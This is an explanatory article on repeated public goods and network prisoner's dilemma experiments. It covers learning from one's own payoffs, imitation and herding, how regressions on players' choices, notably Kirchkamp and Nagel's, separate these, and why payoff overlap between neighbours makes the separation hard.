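# Own payoffs and neighbours' payoffs in repeated public goods games: what regressions on people's choices show about learning, imitation and herding

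## What is the game, and what can players learn from after each round?

A public goods game is a laboratory model of situations in which people pay individually for something they all share, such as clean air. Each player privately decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so people who put in nothing get the same share as people who put in everything. Economists, psychologists and biologists often have the same people play for ten rounds or more, which raises the question of what information players use when they change their choice from one round to the next.

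Players may learn from what their own choices earned, copy other players who earned more, or do what most of the others do. Which of these they do matters for the many mathematical models in which cooperation spreads because players copy successful neighbours. Regressions on people's choices in experiments usually give a player's own payoffs more weight than neighbours' payoffs, which does not fit those models well. One reply is that people do copy others, but they copy whatever is common and ignore what it earns.

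### One round with numbers

In the linear version of the game every token in the pot yields the same return, however many tokens are already there. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, used groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens a round, and paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot. A player $i$ who contributes $g_i$ therefore earns

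$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4).$$

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount a contributor gets back from each token contributed. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by $r$ and splits it among $n$ players, this return is $r/n$, here 1.6/4. According to Nax and Perc (2015), in *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods*, the game is a dilemma only if the return lies between $1/n$ and 1. Below $1/n$, a contribution lowers the group's total payoff, and above 1, even a purely selfish player should contribute.

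Suppose four players, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dot, choose as follows.

| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Gets from the pot | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ben | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cal | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Dot | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If Ann had contributed nothing, the pot would have held 30 tokens instead of 50 and her share would have been 12 instead of 20, but she would have kept her own 20 and earned 32. She gets back 0.4 of each token she contributes, so she loses 0.6 whatever the other three do. Contributing nothing therefore maximises her own income. But each token contributed brings the group 1.6 in total, and each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

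All four players draw the same amount from the pot, so the difference between any two players' earnings equals the difference between their contributions, with the player who gave less earning more. Dot gave 10 less than Cal and earned 10 more. Within a single group, the best earner is therefore always the lowest contributor, and anyone who copies the best earner will give less.

### The same dilemma on a network

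Much of the evidence on imitation comes from a slightly different game. The experimenter places players on a network, for instance a ring or a grid, and each plays only with the neighbours to whom the network links them. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player either cooperates or defects, defecting always pays the individual more, and two cooperators do better than two defectors. A player with $k$ neighbours picks one action and takes it towards all of them. Cooperating costs $c$ per neighbour and gives each neighbour a benefit $b$, so a player with $n_C$ cooperating neighbours earns

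$$\pi = b\,n_C - c\,k \ \text{ if cooperating}, \qquad \pi = b\,n_C \ \text{ if defecting}.$$

Defecting saves a player $ck$ whatever the neighbours do, but if everybody cooperates, each player earns $k(b-c)$, which is positive when $b > c$.

This is in effect a local public goods game, because the player cannot reward one neighbour and withhold from another. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), who ran such a game on rings for *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, say for this reason that it is closer to a repeated public goods game than to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algebra agrees. One token contributed in the four-player game above costs the giver 0.6 net and hands 0.4 to each of three others, which is the network formula with $k=3$, $b=0.4$ and $c=0.2$. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) states the general version: one linear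 public goods interaction in a group of $n$ is equivalent to each player having $n-1$ pairwise interactions. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, likewise reduce a group game in which each cooperator benefits every co-player to a set of pairwise games. They add that the public goods game is the milder dilemma at the same nominal cost, since there a cooperator keeps a share of their own contribution. (The 0.6 above already nets that share out.)

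Some experiments print the payoffs as a table of four outcomes and never mention $b$ or $c$, but both are usually easy to work out from the table. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) paid two cooperators 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. Switching to cooperation therefore costs a player 10 cents per neighbour and gives each neighbour 30 cents.

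The equivalence holds for unstructured populations, but on a network two neighbours no longer share the same partners, so a cooperator can out-earn a defector. Suppose a run of cooperators sits next to a run of defectors on a ring where each player has two neighbours, with $b=60$ and $c=10$, one of the combinations that Rand and colleagues used. The last cooperator in the run has one cooperating neighbour and earns 40. This player sees the neighbouring defector earn 60 and the neighbouring cooperator earn 100. Copying the best earner now means continuing to cooperate, which could never happen inside a single group. Network reciprocity, the theoretical result that clusters of cooperators can survive on a network, builds on this possibility.

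### What players see

After each round, the experimenter can show a player three kinds of information: the player's own payoff, the neighbours' choices, and the neighbours' payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues showed all three, with the player's own choice and payoff beside those of each of four neighbours. Fischbacher and Gächter told players only the sum of contributions in their group. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed players in some groups their own payoffs, in some their groupmates' choices, in some both, and in some neither, but never showed anyone a groupmate's payoff. Several early network experiments also withheld neighbours' payoffs, so, as Rand and colleagues remark, their players could not have copied successful neighbours.

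In a group game, much of this information is redundant for a player who knows the formula and does the arithmetic. Cal kept 10 tokens and earned 30, so 20 came from the pot, which means the pot held 50 and the other three put in 40. Seeing each person's contribution would also let Cal work out everyone's earnings. On a network, a neighbour's payoff also depends on that neighbour's other neighbours, whom the player may not see, so showing it can give the player new information. Players may not do the arithmetic, however. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* points out that experimenters normally show players their own payoffs after each round, which would seem unnecessary if everyone understood the game from the start.

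### Five ways to use it

Suppose Cal, who gave 10 tokens and earned 30, now has to choose again.

**Own-payoff learning** means changing one's choice according to what one's own past choices earned. In Nax and Perc's version, players become more likely to contribute after raising their contribution and earning more, or lowering it and earning less. They become less likely to contribute after raising it and earning less, or lowering it and earning more. If either the choice or the payoff stayed the same, the player's contribution changes at random. Say Cal gave 15 in the round before, while the other three gave the same 40 as now. Cal earned 27 then and 30 after the cut, so under this rule Cal becomes less likely to contribute.

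The rule needs no knowledge of the game, and it can mislead players. Suppose instead that Cal had given 5 in the earlier round and the others only 20 between them. Cal would have earned 25 then and 30 now, and would conclude that giving more pays, when the payoff rose because the others gave more. Nax and Perc show that when several players happen to raise their contributions together, such mistaken lessons can sustain a fair amount of contributing among players who care only about their own payoffs.

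**Copying the successful** means adopting a neighbour's choice because that neighbour earned more. The bluntest version is to imitate the best earner in sight, which sends Cal to Dot's contribution of zero. Most models soften this with the Fermi rule. The player compares their own payoff with a neighbour's, calls the neighbour's lead $\Delta\pi$ (negative if the neighbour earned less), and copies with probability

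$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta\pi}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the selection intensity, or how strongly payoff differences affect who is copied. With $\beta=1$, a player copies a neighbour who is 2 units ahead 88% of the time and one who is 2 units behind 12% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, those figures are 55% and 45%. As $\beta$ grows very large, the player always copies a better earner and never a worse one. At $\beta=0$, payoffs have no effect and the player copies the neighbour half the time. In some models the player looks at a random neighbour, while Traulsen and colleagues used the best earner among those who had chosen differently.

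**Herding** means adopting a choice because many neighbours make it, regardless of what it earns them. One simple rule is to do what the majority of one's neighbours did. Two of Cal's three neighbours gave 20, so Cal gives 20, although those two earned least. Under softer rules, the chance of adopting a choice rises with the number of neighbours who already make it, and Sheng and colleagues consider cases where it rises faster or slower than in proportion to that number. The Fermi rule also approaches herding as payoffs have less influence, because a player who picks a neighbour at random and ignores payoffs tends to adopt common choices.

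**Conditional cooperation** means contributing more when others contribute more, and the usual explanation is a preference for reciprocity or fairness. Fischbacher and Gächter measured it by asking 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table: how much would you give if the others gave 0 on average, if they gave 1, and so on up to 20? The average answer was close to a straight line,

$$\text{own contribution} = 0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{others' average contribution}.$$

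The others in Cal's group gave 13.3 tokens on average, so the line gives 6.6 tokens for Cal. Players who herd and players who cooperate conditionally both respond to what their neighbours do, and neither group needs to know the neighbours' payoffs. They differ in motive, which a record of choices does not show.

**Best response** means choosing whatever earns the player most, given what they expect the others to do. In the linear game it hardly counts as a way of using feedback, because a selfish player does best by contributing zero whatever the others choose, as *The stability of conditional cooperation* explains. Repetition could complicate this, since contributing now might lead others to contribute later. But if everyone is selfish and knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to contribute in that round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Fischbacher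 and Gächter reshuffled their groups every round to limit such calculations about future rounds.

### The usual course of play

Players start by contributing about half of what they have and then give less. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of two decades of experiments, put typical contributions in a simple one-round game at 40% to 60% of the group's best outcome. It also reproduces data from Isaac, Walker and Thomas, who found that average contributions in ten-round games fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the last. Fischbacher and Gächter's players started at about 8 tokens of 20, and contributions fell over time in all six sessions. Across 237 games that Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite for comparison, contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round.

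Contributions do not always fall sharply, and they usually stay above zero. In the Isaac, Walker and Thomas data, they fell from 43% to 17% when the marginal per capita return was 0.3, but only from 60% to 57% when it was 0.75. Cooperation can start higher in network games. In the Traulsen and colleagues study, about 70% of players cooperated at first, though cooperation then tended to decline. Economists and biologists still disagree about whether learning or disappointment drives the decline.

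### What a regression on choices measures

Each of these experiments records hundreds or thousands of choices, along with what the player had just seen before each one. A regression summarizes this data in one equation, which predicts a player's next choice from a weighted sum of the pieces of information the researcher selects. A computer finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to what people did. Each weight, called a coefficient, is the change in the predicted choice when that piece of information is one unit larger and everything else in the equation stays the same.

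A predictor's coefficient can depend heavily on which other predictors are included, as in a regression on 1,400 contributions from Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment. With the round number as the only predictor, its coefficient was −0.64, meaning that players gave about two thirds of a token less with each round. The researchers then added what each player expected the others to give, and what the player's own filled-in table implied for that expectation. The coefficient on the round number shrank to −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, because the new predictors accounted for the fall in contributions. The coefficient on expectations was 0.64, so of two players in the same round whose tables implied the same contribution, the one who expected a token more from the others gave about 0.64 tokens more. The three predictors together accounted for only about a third of the variation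 in contributions.

When the choice is a plain yes or no, such as whether to cooperate, researchers usually fit the logarithm of the odds instead of the choice itself. The Fermi rule already has this form, since it rearranges to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\Delta\pi.$$

If people followed the rule exactly, a regression of copying on payoff differences would return $\beta$ as its coefficient. An experiment can therefore estimate selection intensity, which in a model is a parameter the modeller sets.

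The two coefficients that matter most for the question of imitation are the own-payoff coefficient and the neighbour-payoff coefficient, which are the weights of a player's own payoff information and the neighbours' in predicting the player's next choice. Their sizes are comparable only if both payoffs are in the same unit, because a coefficient is 100 times as large when payoffs are measured in euros as when they are measured in cents. People who learn from their own payoffs should produce a large own-payoff coefficient, and people who copy the successful should produce a large neighbour-payoff coefficient. Selfish best responders in the linear game would produce zeros throughout. People who herd ignore payoffs, so their neighbour-payoff coefficient should be close to zero once the equation includes what the neighbours chose.

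## What did Kirchkamp and Nagel find when they regressed choices on own and neighbours' payoffs?

Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel estimated both coefficients with data from repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that the own-payoff coefficient was larger. In *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* (2007), they concluded that naive imitation, or copying the successful, "may be negligible" among real players, although many spatial models of cooperation rely on it. They had been working on the question since at least 2000, and their wording became more cautious over that time.

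### Why copying should favour cooperation on a circle

In *Economic Networks in the Laboratory*, a survey of early network experiments, Kosfeld explains that Kirchkamp and Nagel wanted to test a prediction from a 1998 model by Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked. In that model, network reciprocity sustains cooperation if players interact only with their neighbours and copy whatever is successful.

A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose a long run of cooperators sits next to a long run of defectors on a circle, and each player's neighbours are the two nearest players on either side. Cooperating costs 10 cents per neighbour and gives each neighbour 30 cents. (These are the payoffs of Traulsen and colleagues, which serve here only as an illustration.)

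| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Earns (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Third cooperator from the border | 4 | 80 |
| Second cooperator from the border | 3 | 50 |
| Cooperator at the border | 2 | 20 |
| Defector at the border | 2 | 60 |
| Second defector from the border | 1 | 30 |
| Third defector from the border | 0 | 0 |

The cooperator at the border earns 20 and sees a defector who earns 60 and a cooperator who earns 80. If players copy the highest earner they can see, this player keeps cooperating. The defector at the border sees no cooperator who earns more than 50, so this player keeps defecting and the border does not move. With a benefit $b$ and a cost $c$ per neighbour, the cooperators at the border keep cooperating when $b > 2c$. When $b > 4c$, the defectors at the border also start cooperating, and the cluster grows by one player at each end every round.

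This does not work in a closed group of five, where defectors always earn more than cooperators (70 cents more with these payoffs). Players who copy the best earner will all defect in the next round, unless all five cooperated to begin with. Naive imitation therefore predicts more cooperation on circles than in groups. Kirchkamp and Nagel note that the prediction holds whether or not players have the same number of partners in both arrangements.

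### The experiment

In the 2001 version that Kosfeld describes, 18 people played on a circle of this kind, with four neighbours each. Others played in isolated groups of five, in effect a small public goods game, so they also had four partners. Everyone played 80 rounds and had to choose the same action towards all partners. After each round, players saw what each partner had chosen and earned, so they had all the information they needed to copy a successful neighbour. Kirchkamp and Nagel also compared different information conditions.

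Giving each player four partners in both settings makes the populations differ in size. On the circle, 18 people influence one another directly or indirectly, compared with only five in a group. A difference between circles and groups might therefore come from the overlapping neighbourhoods or from the larger population. Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015), in *Networks in the laboratory*, make this objection to two earlier experiments that used the same kind of comparison for coordination games, in which players gain by choosing the same action.

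Choi and colleagues describe the 2007 experiment somewhat differently from Kosfeld. In their account, 18 to 20 people played either on a network where each had four neighbours or in a population split into two or three fully connected groups. These groups would have averaged six to ten members, giving each person more partners than the players on the circle had. The two descriptions probably concern different treatments, since Kirchkamp and Nagel compared neighbourhoods of several sizes.

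### Cooperation collapsed on the circle and lasted in the groups

Kosfeld reports that about 30% of players cooperated at first, both on the circle and in groups. Cooperation then fell to below 5% on the circle but stayed at roughly 30% in groups, which is the reverse of what naive imitation predicts.

Other accounts of the experiments describe a weaker contrast. Choi and colleagues take the main finding of the 2007 article to be that network structure had no effect on cooperation. Kirchkamp and Nagel (2002), in *Reinforcement, repeated games, and local interaction*, had reported "either the opposite or no difference", and in 2007 they wrote that the opposite may hold with some neighbourhoods. So it would be too strong to say that circles reduce cooperation in general, but none of these accounts reports the extra cooperation on circles that the theory predicted.

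The collapse of cooperation on the circle is weaker evidence against imitation than it might seem, because a cluster of cooperators has to exist before anyone can copy its members. With the illustrative payoffs above, a cluster needs five cooperators in a row to survive among players who copy the best earner. If 30% of players cooperate in the first round, regardless of where they sit, a circle of 18 contains such a run only about 3% of the time. Even if everyone had been a strict imitator, cooperation would therefore have died out on most circles, unless occasional random switches happened to build a cluster.

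The groups are a bigger problem for the imitation theory. At the same starting rate, only about one group in 400 would begin with five cooperators. In all the others, strict imitators would stop cooperating after one round, yet the groups kept up a cooperation rate of about 30% over 80 rounds. If players only tended to copy better earners, cooperation would decline more slowly, but it would still decline, because defectors in a mixed group always earn more than cooperators.

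### The regression

Cooperation rates are only indirect evidence about learning, since many combinations of rules could produce the same average. Kirchkamp and Nagel therefore also estimated a learning model from individual choices. Hou, She and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, a theoretical study that tries to reproduce the result, describe the regression as relating the probability of cooperating in the next round to three things. Written as a plain weighted sum, that is

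$$P(\text{cooperate at } t+1) = \beta_0 + \beta_s\, s_t + \beta_{\text{own}}\,\Delta_{\text{own}} + \beta_{\text{other}}\,\Delta_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the player's current choice (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection), $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the player's own payoff information, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the neighbours' payoff information.

The regression has to include the player's present choice, $s_t$, because people often repeat a choice out of habit. Defectors tend to earn more than cooperators, so without $s_t$, a player who kept defecting out of habit would look like someone who had learned from a high payoff. With it, the payoff coefficients reflect differences among players who have just made the same choice.

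A player's latest payoff alone would be a poor predictor of cooperation, since a payoff of 60 cents should encourage a defector to defect again and a cooperator to cooperate again. The payoff terms in the regression therefore have to compare cooperating with defecting. One simple measure is what cooperation earned minus what defection earned, calculated once for the player and once for the neighbours.

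The defector at the border in the table has just earned 60 cents. If this player cooperated in an earlier round, when two neighbours also cooperated, and earned 20 cents, then in their own experience cooperation earned 40 cents less than defection. But the two cooperating neighbours have just earned 20 and 50 cents, an average of 35, while the two defecting neighbours earned 30 and 0, an average of 15, so among the neighbours cooperation earned 20 cents more. A player who learns only from their own payoffs will keep defecting, while one who looks only at the neighbours' payoffs will start to cooperate. Cases like this, in which own and neighbours' payoffs favour different choices, are especially useful for estimating the two coefficients separately.

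Kirchkamp and Nagel found that $\beta_{\text{own}}$ was larger than $\beta_{\text{other}}$. Hou and colleagues report this ordering but not the sizes of the coefficients. In their summary, players do imitate sometimes but seem to learn primarily from experience. Kosfeld reports that, both on circles and in groups, people learned mainly by positive reinforcement, repeating choices that had paid off for themselves, and that copying neighbours' successful choices did not drive learning in either setting.

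Kirchkamp and Nagel (2000), in *Repeated Game Strategies in Local and Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that reinforcement played a more important role in spatial structures than in spaceless ones.

Kirchkamp and Nagel found a larger coefficient on own payoffs than on neighbours' payoffs, but the neighbour-payoff coefficient need not be zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-cent advantage in a player's own experience raised the chance of cooperating by 8 percentage points, and the same advantage among neighbours raised it by 3. The ordering would match their result, but imitation would still matter. The ordering alone therefore doesn't show that imitation is negligible, since a model in which players mostly learn from experience and occasionally copy a successful neighbour could also produce it.

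A regression of this kind may not identify the rule that people follow, because a player's own payoff already depends on what the neighbours did. Hou and colleagues also interpret the small coefficient on neighbours' payoffs differently, as a sign that people copy their neighbours' choices and largely ignore what those choices earn.

### Why would people who learn from their own payoffs keep cooperating?

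Reinforcement easily explains the collapse of cooperation on the circle. With the illustrative payoffs, cooperating costs a player 40 cents that round, whatever the neighbours choose. A player who tries both actions while the neighbours' behaviour stays the same will therefore learn to defect.

The same argument applies to the groups, yet cooperation lasted there. Kosfeld points out that cooperation by itself should receive no reinforcement in either arrangement, so reinforcement alone cannot explain why groups cooperated more.

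Part of the answer is that the neighbours' behaviour changed. Kirchkamp and Nagel found that cooperating increased a player's own payoff in the groups but not on the circle, and Kosfeld adds that people in groups were more inclined to cooperate when others did. If a player gives up 40 cents by cooperating, and this leads partners to cooperate twice later when they would otherwise have defected, the player gets 60 cents back. Someone who looks only at their own earnings could then learn that cooperation pays, without caring about fairness or copying anyone.

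It is less clear why this should happen in groups and not on a circle. One possible reason is that a favour returns more easily to the person who did it in a closed group. Any two members of a group of five have the other three as common partners. On the circle, adjacent players have only two common partners, and players two places apart have one. When a neighbour on the circle returns a player's cooperation, some of the benefit goes to people the first player never plays with. Those people may respond by cooperating too, but the first player gains nothing directly from it.

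Kirchkamp and Nagel (2000), in *Local and Group Interaction in Prisoners' Dilemmas*, gave a more strategic explanation, attributing the difference between circles and groups partly to different learning and partly to players using cooperation as a signal. A player might cooperate at a loss for a round or two to show the others that they are willing to cooperate. This makes more sense when all the partners who see the signal also play with one another. Kosfeld considers the question open and suggests that psychological factors other than strategic reasoning may be involved.

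If players do signal and reciprocate, a model that goes from one round to the next will miss some of what they do. A player might follow a repeated-game strategy, such as "cooperate if at least two of my partners cooperated last time". This player will switch between cooperation and defection without having learned anything new.

Kirchkamp and Nagel took up this difficulty in two companion papers. The first, from 2000, starts with a model in which each player chooses one action and keeps it for the whole game. It then allows simple repeated-game strategies that stay fixed, and after that strategies that can change during play. By 2002 Kirchkamp and Nagel had a model in which players choose among repeated-game strategies by simple reinforcement, and they measured how well it explained the observed behaviour. Players in such a model still learn from their own payoffs, but they learn how to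 respond to others, so reinforcement and reciprocity can both influence the same player's choices.

### From "a negligible factor" to "may be negligible"

Kirchkamp and Nagel made their strongest claim about imitation in their first working paper, *Local and group interaction in prisoners' dilemma experiments* (2000). They wrote that imitation "is a negligible factor" and that reinforcement learning, together with strategic behaviour under specific conditions, drove people's choices. They also gave a version of this paper the subtitle *imitate locally, think globally*, which seems to conflict with that conclusion.

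*No imitation* (Kirchkamp and Nagel 2003) has a blunter title than their paper from three years earlier but makes a milder claim. It set out to disentangle imitation, reinforcement and reciprocity, and found that imitation was "often a negligible factor" and that behaviour was "predominantly" a matter of reinforcement. *Learning and cooperation in network experiments* (Kirchkamp and Nagel 2005) keeps the word "often" and attributes the low cooperation they observed to the lack of imitation. The 2007 journal article says that imitation "may be negligible".

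Robustness tests seem to explain at most part of the softer wording on imitation. Kirchkamp and Nagel announce tests of their estimator's robustness in the 2005 summary, two years after "often" first appeared, and the wording on imitation did not change in that version. The tests may have contributed to the final change from "often" to "may be", but the range of situations had also grown by then. The 2000 and 2003 summaries describe one comparison, between players who interact only with neighbours and players who interact with everyone, while those of 2005 and 2007 mention neighbourhoods of different sizes and structures. A result that varies from one neighbourhood to another calls for more careful wording, even if the original estimates were sound.

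A circle of 18 people who play 80 rounds produces 1,440 choices, but these are far from independent, because the players react to one another throughout. An estimator that treated them as independent would make the coefficients look more precise than they are. A neighbour-payoff coefficient can be hard to distinguish from zero either because imitation is rare or because the estimate is too imprecise to detect it, so a small coefficient supports calling the effect negligible only if the estimate is also precise.

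## Can a regression on choices separate learning from one's own payoffs and copying?

Kirchkamp and Nagel's large own-payoff coefficient could reflect either people learning from what they earned or people simply following their neighbours, because a player's payoff depends on what the neighbours did. A regression can separate these explanations only if it compares cases in which they predict different choices.

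### A payoff reveals how many neighbours cooperated

Take the network game with $k=4$ neighbours, a benefit $b=5$ and a cost $c=1$ per neighbour. Let $s$ be 1 for a player who cooperated and 0 for one who defected. The player's payoff is then

$$\pi = 5\,n_C - 4s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_C = \frac{\pi + 4s}{5}.$$

Anyone who knows a player's choice and payoff can work out how many of that player's neighbours cooperated. For example, a defector who earned 10 and a cooperator who earned 6 each had two cooperating neighbours.

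Now suppose a herder cooperates with probability $0.1 + 0.2\,n_C$ and pays no attention to payoffs. Substituting for $n_C$ gives

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = 0.1 + 0.04\,\pi + 0.16\,s.$$

A regression on the present choice and own payoff would fit this player perfectly. The own-payoff coefficient would be 0.04, as if each extra unit earned made the player 4 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If the researcher added the neighbours' payoffs, the new coefficient would be zero because the fit is already perfect. The player only copies others, but would seem to learn from their own payoffs and never copy anyone. A conditional cooperator who responded to neighbours in the same way would produce the same results.

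Adding $n_C$ to the regression does not solve this, because the three predictors are then perfectly collinear. Each is an exact weighted sum of the other two, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. Kirchkamp and Nagel's estimates avoid exact collinearity if their own-payoff term compares what cooperating and defecting earned, since that comparison also depends on earlier rounds.

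Neighbours' payoffs do contain something new on a network. Let $q$ be the average number of cooperators among each neighbour's three other partners. The neighbours' average payoff is

$$\bar\pi_{\text{other}} = 5\,(s+q) - n_C.$$

The player's own choice and payoff already determine $s$ and $n_C$, so only $q$ adds information. The coefficient on neighbours' payoffs therefore depends on how players react to the behaviour of people they may never play with.

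### Inside one group, the overlap is complete

In a single public goods group even $q$ disappears, because everyone has the same partners. Take the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, and let $m$ be the average contribution of the other three. A player who gives $g$ earns $20 - 0.6g + 1.2m$, and the others earn $20 + 0.4g + 0.2m$ on average. Both payoffs follow from $g$ and $m$, so a regression can include only two of these four quantities. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

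$$\bar\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi = g - m.$$

The other three players' average earnings exceed a player's own by exactly as much as the player's contribution exceeds their average contribution. Suppose one player ignores payoffs and always moves halfway towards the others' average contribution. Another player responds only to payoffs, cutting their contribution by half of the others' lead in average earnings, or raising it by half of their own lead. These two players make identical choices in every round.

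Copying the best earner is easier to tell apart from herding, because it always means matching the lowest contribution in the group, whatever most members gave. A researcher could therefore include the lowest contribution in the regression alongside the average. A large coefficient on the lowest contribution would still not prove that payoffs matter, since people may cut their contributions because they resent giving more than a groupmate.

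### What people do after defecting

On a network, own-payoff learning and herding make opposite predictions for players who have just defected. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 20. An own-payoff learner should take this as a reason to defect again, whereas a herder should switch to cooperation. A cooperator with the same four neighbours earns 16 and should cooperate again under both rules.

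To put numbers on this, the table uses a learning rule from Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*. Each player has a probability $p$ of cooperating and an aspiration level, which is the payoff above which they are satisfied. Satisfied players become more likely to repeat their choice and dissatisfied players less likely, by an amount that depends on

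$$\sigma = \tanh\big(h(\pi - A)\big),$$

where $A$ is the aspiration level and $h$ is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. A satisfied cooperator raises $p$ by $(1-p)\sigma$, and a satisfied defector lowers it by $p\sigma$. A dissatisfied cooperator lowers $p$ by $p|\sigma|$, and a dissatisfied defector raises it by $(1-p)|\sigma|$. The learners in the table start at $p=0.5$, with $A=-2$ and $h=0.1$.

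| Cooperating neighbours | Herder's next chance of cooperating | Learner who cooperated: payoff, next chance | Learner who defected: payoff, next chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −4, 40% | 0, 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 6, 83% | 10, 8% |
| 4 | 90% | 16, 97% | 20, 1% |

A researcher can test whether players copy their neighbours or learn from their own payoffs by estimating how cooperation responds to the number of cooperating neighbours, separately for players who just cooperated and players who just defected. The slope should be positive in both cases for herders, but for own-payoff learners it should be positive after cooperating and negative after defecting.

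People who both herd and learn from their own payoffs will show a mix of the two patterns. Suppose that, for each cooperating neighbour, herding adds 10 percentage points to the chance of cooperating, while own-payoff learning adds 8 points after cooperating and subtracts 8 after defecting. The slopes would then be 18 after cooperating and 2 after defecting. This is moody conditional cooperation, in which people respond strongly to neighbours after cooperating and weakly or not at all after defecting. Hou and colleagues explain it in much this way. A flat slope after defecting could therefore come from two strong influences that cancel out.

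The test does not separate own-payoff learning from copying successful players. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 20, and none of those neighbours can earn more than 11, because each gets nothing from the defector. Someone who copies the best earner will therefore keep defecting, as will someone who learns from their own payoffs.

A defector with two cooperating neighbours is more useful for that purpose. The defector earns 10, while each cooperating neighbour earns between −4 and 11, depending on their other partners. A player who copies the best earner will switch to cooperation if one of the cooperating neighbours earns 11 and no defecting neighbour earns as much, but will keep defecting if both cooperating neighbours earn −4. Herding and own-payoff learning predict no difference between these cases, because the number of cooperating neighbours and the player's own payoff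 are the same in both.

### Learners who look like conditional cooperators

Ezaki and colleagues showed that a plain regression on neighbours' choices can mislead. They simulated 100 players on a grid, each with four neighbours, for 25 rounds. The players learned only from their own payoffs and had no information about what anyone else did. Yet they were more likely to cooperate after rounds in which more neighbours had cooperated, as conditional cooperators would be. The exception was after rounds in which they had defected themselves, when their response to neighbours' cooperation was flat or slightly negative. Ezaki and colleagues found similar patterns in closed groups of five and in a four-player public goods game.

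The result depends on the aspiration level. It appeared when players aspired to more than a lone cooperator earns but less than they would get if everyone defected. The table's −2 is in this range. With a higher aspiration, the slope after defecting became clearly negative and the simulated players no longer resembled human ones. With a very low aspiration, every outcome satisfied the players, and they hardly responded to their neighbours. The slope after defecting was flatter in the simulations than in the table, probably because players who defect tend to have a low $p$ already and cannot lower it much further.

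In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017), 200 students in Japan played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game, in groups of four. Half kept the same partners within each game, and half got new ones every round. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, students cooperated more when more of their groupmates had cooperated, even if they had just defected themselves. In earlier experiments, people who had just defected cooperated no more, or less, when more groupmates had cooperated.

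By the test above, a rising response after defecting suggests herding or conditional cooperation. But when Horita and colleagues fitted several rules to the same choices, two own-payoff rules fitted slightly better than moody conditional cooperation, with a mean squared error of 0.16 compared with 0.18. In the public goods game with fixed partners, moody conditional cooperation fitted better, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.09. Simulations of the fitted own-payoff rules also reproduced the moody patterns in the data.

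This is puzzling, because under those rules a high payoff from defecting should encourage more defection. The likely explanation is that fixed groups come to differ in how much they cooperate. In a group where cooperation has earned high payoffs, every member is likely to cooperate, including someone who happened to defect in the last round. Defectors with many cooperating groupmates mostly come from such groups, so they often return to cooperation regardless of what they just earned. To avoid this problem, a researcher would have to compare the same player across rounds, or at least control for how much the player cooperated earlier.

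### Other ways to break the overlap

A regression can also compare players by what they earned the last time they chose the other action. Suppose two defectors each have two cooperating neighbours and earn 10. The last time they cooperated, one had four cooperating neighbours and earned 16, while the other had one and earned 1. A herder who looks only at the latest round would act the same way in both situations, but an own-payoff learner would lean towards cooperating in the first and defecting in the second. Players who have never switched cannot be compared this way. The comparison is also less informative if people follow what their neighbours did over several rounds, because a player who remembers a high payoff from cooperating also remembers many neighbours cooperating.

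The experimenter can also vary the number of neighbours. Defectors with two, four and eight neighbours all earn 10 if each has two cooperating neighbours, but the share of neighbours cooperating is 100%, 50% and 25%. If herders respond to the share, they will behave differently in these positions, while own-payoff learners will not. This method separates the two only if the experimenter adds up the payoffs from all neighbours. If players receive the average instead, the share can again be calculated exactly from the payoff.

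Experimenters can also make some rules impossible to follow by controlling what players see. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* compares networks where players know their neighbours' payoffs with networks where they do not. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separate information about players' own payoffs from information about their groupmates' choices.

### Hazards in the estimates

Even when the rules predict different choices, the sizes of the two payoff coefficients can be misleading. They are not fully comparable even if both payoffs are measured in the same unit, because an average over four neighbours usually varies less than one player's payoff. Suppose own payoffs typically vary by 6 units and the neighbours' average by 3, with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06. Typical variation in own payoffs then changes the chance of cooperating by 24 percentage points, compared with 18 for the neighbours'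 average, even though the neighbours' coefficient is larger.

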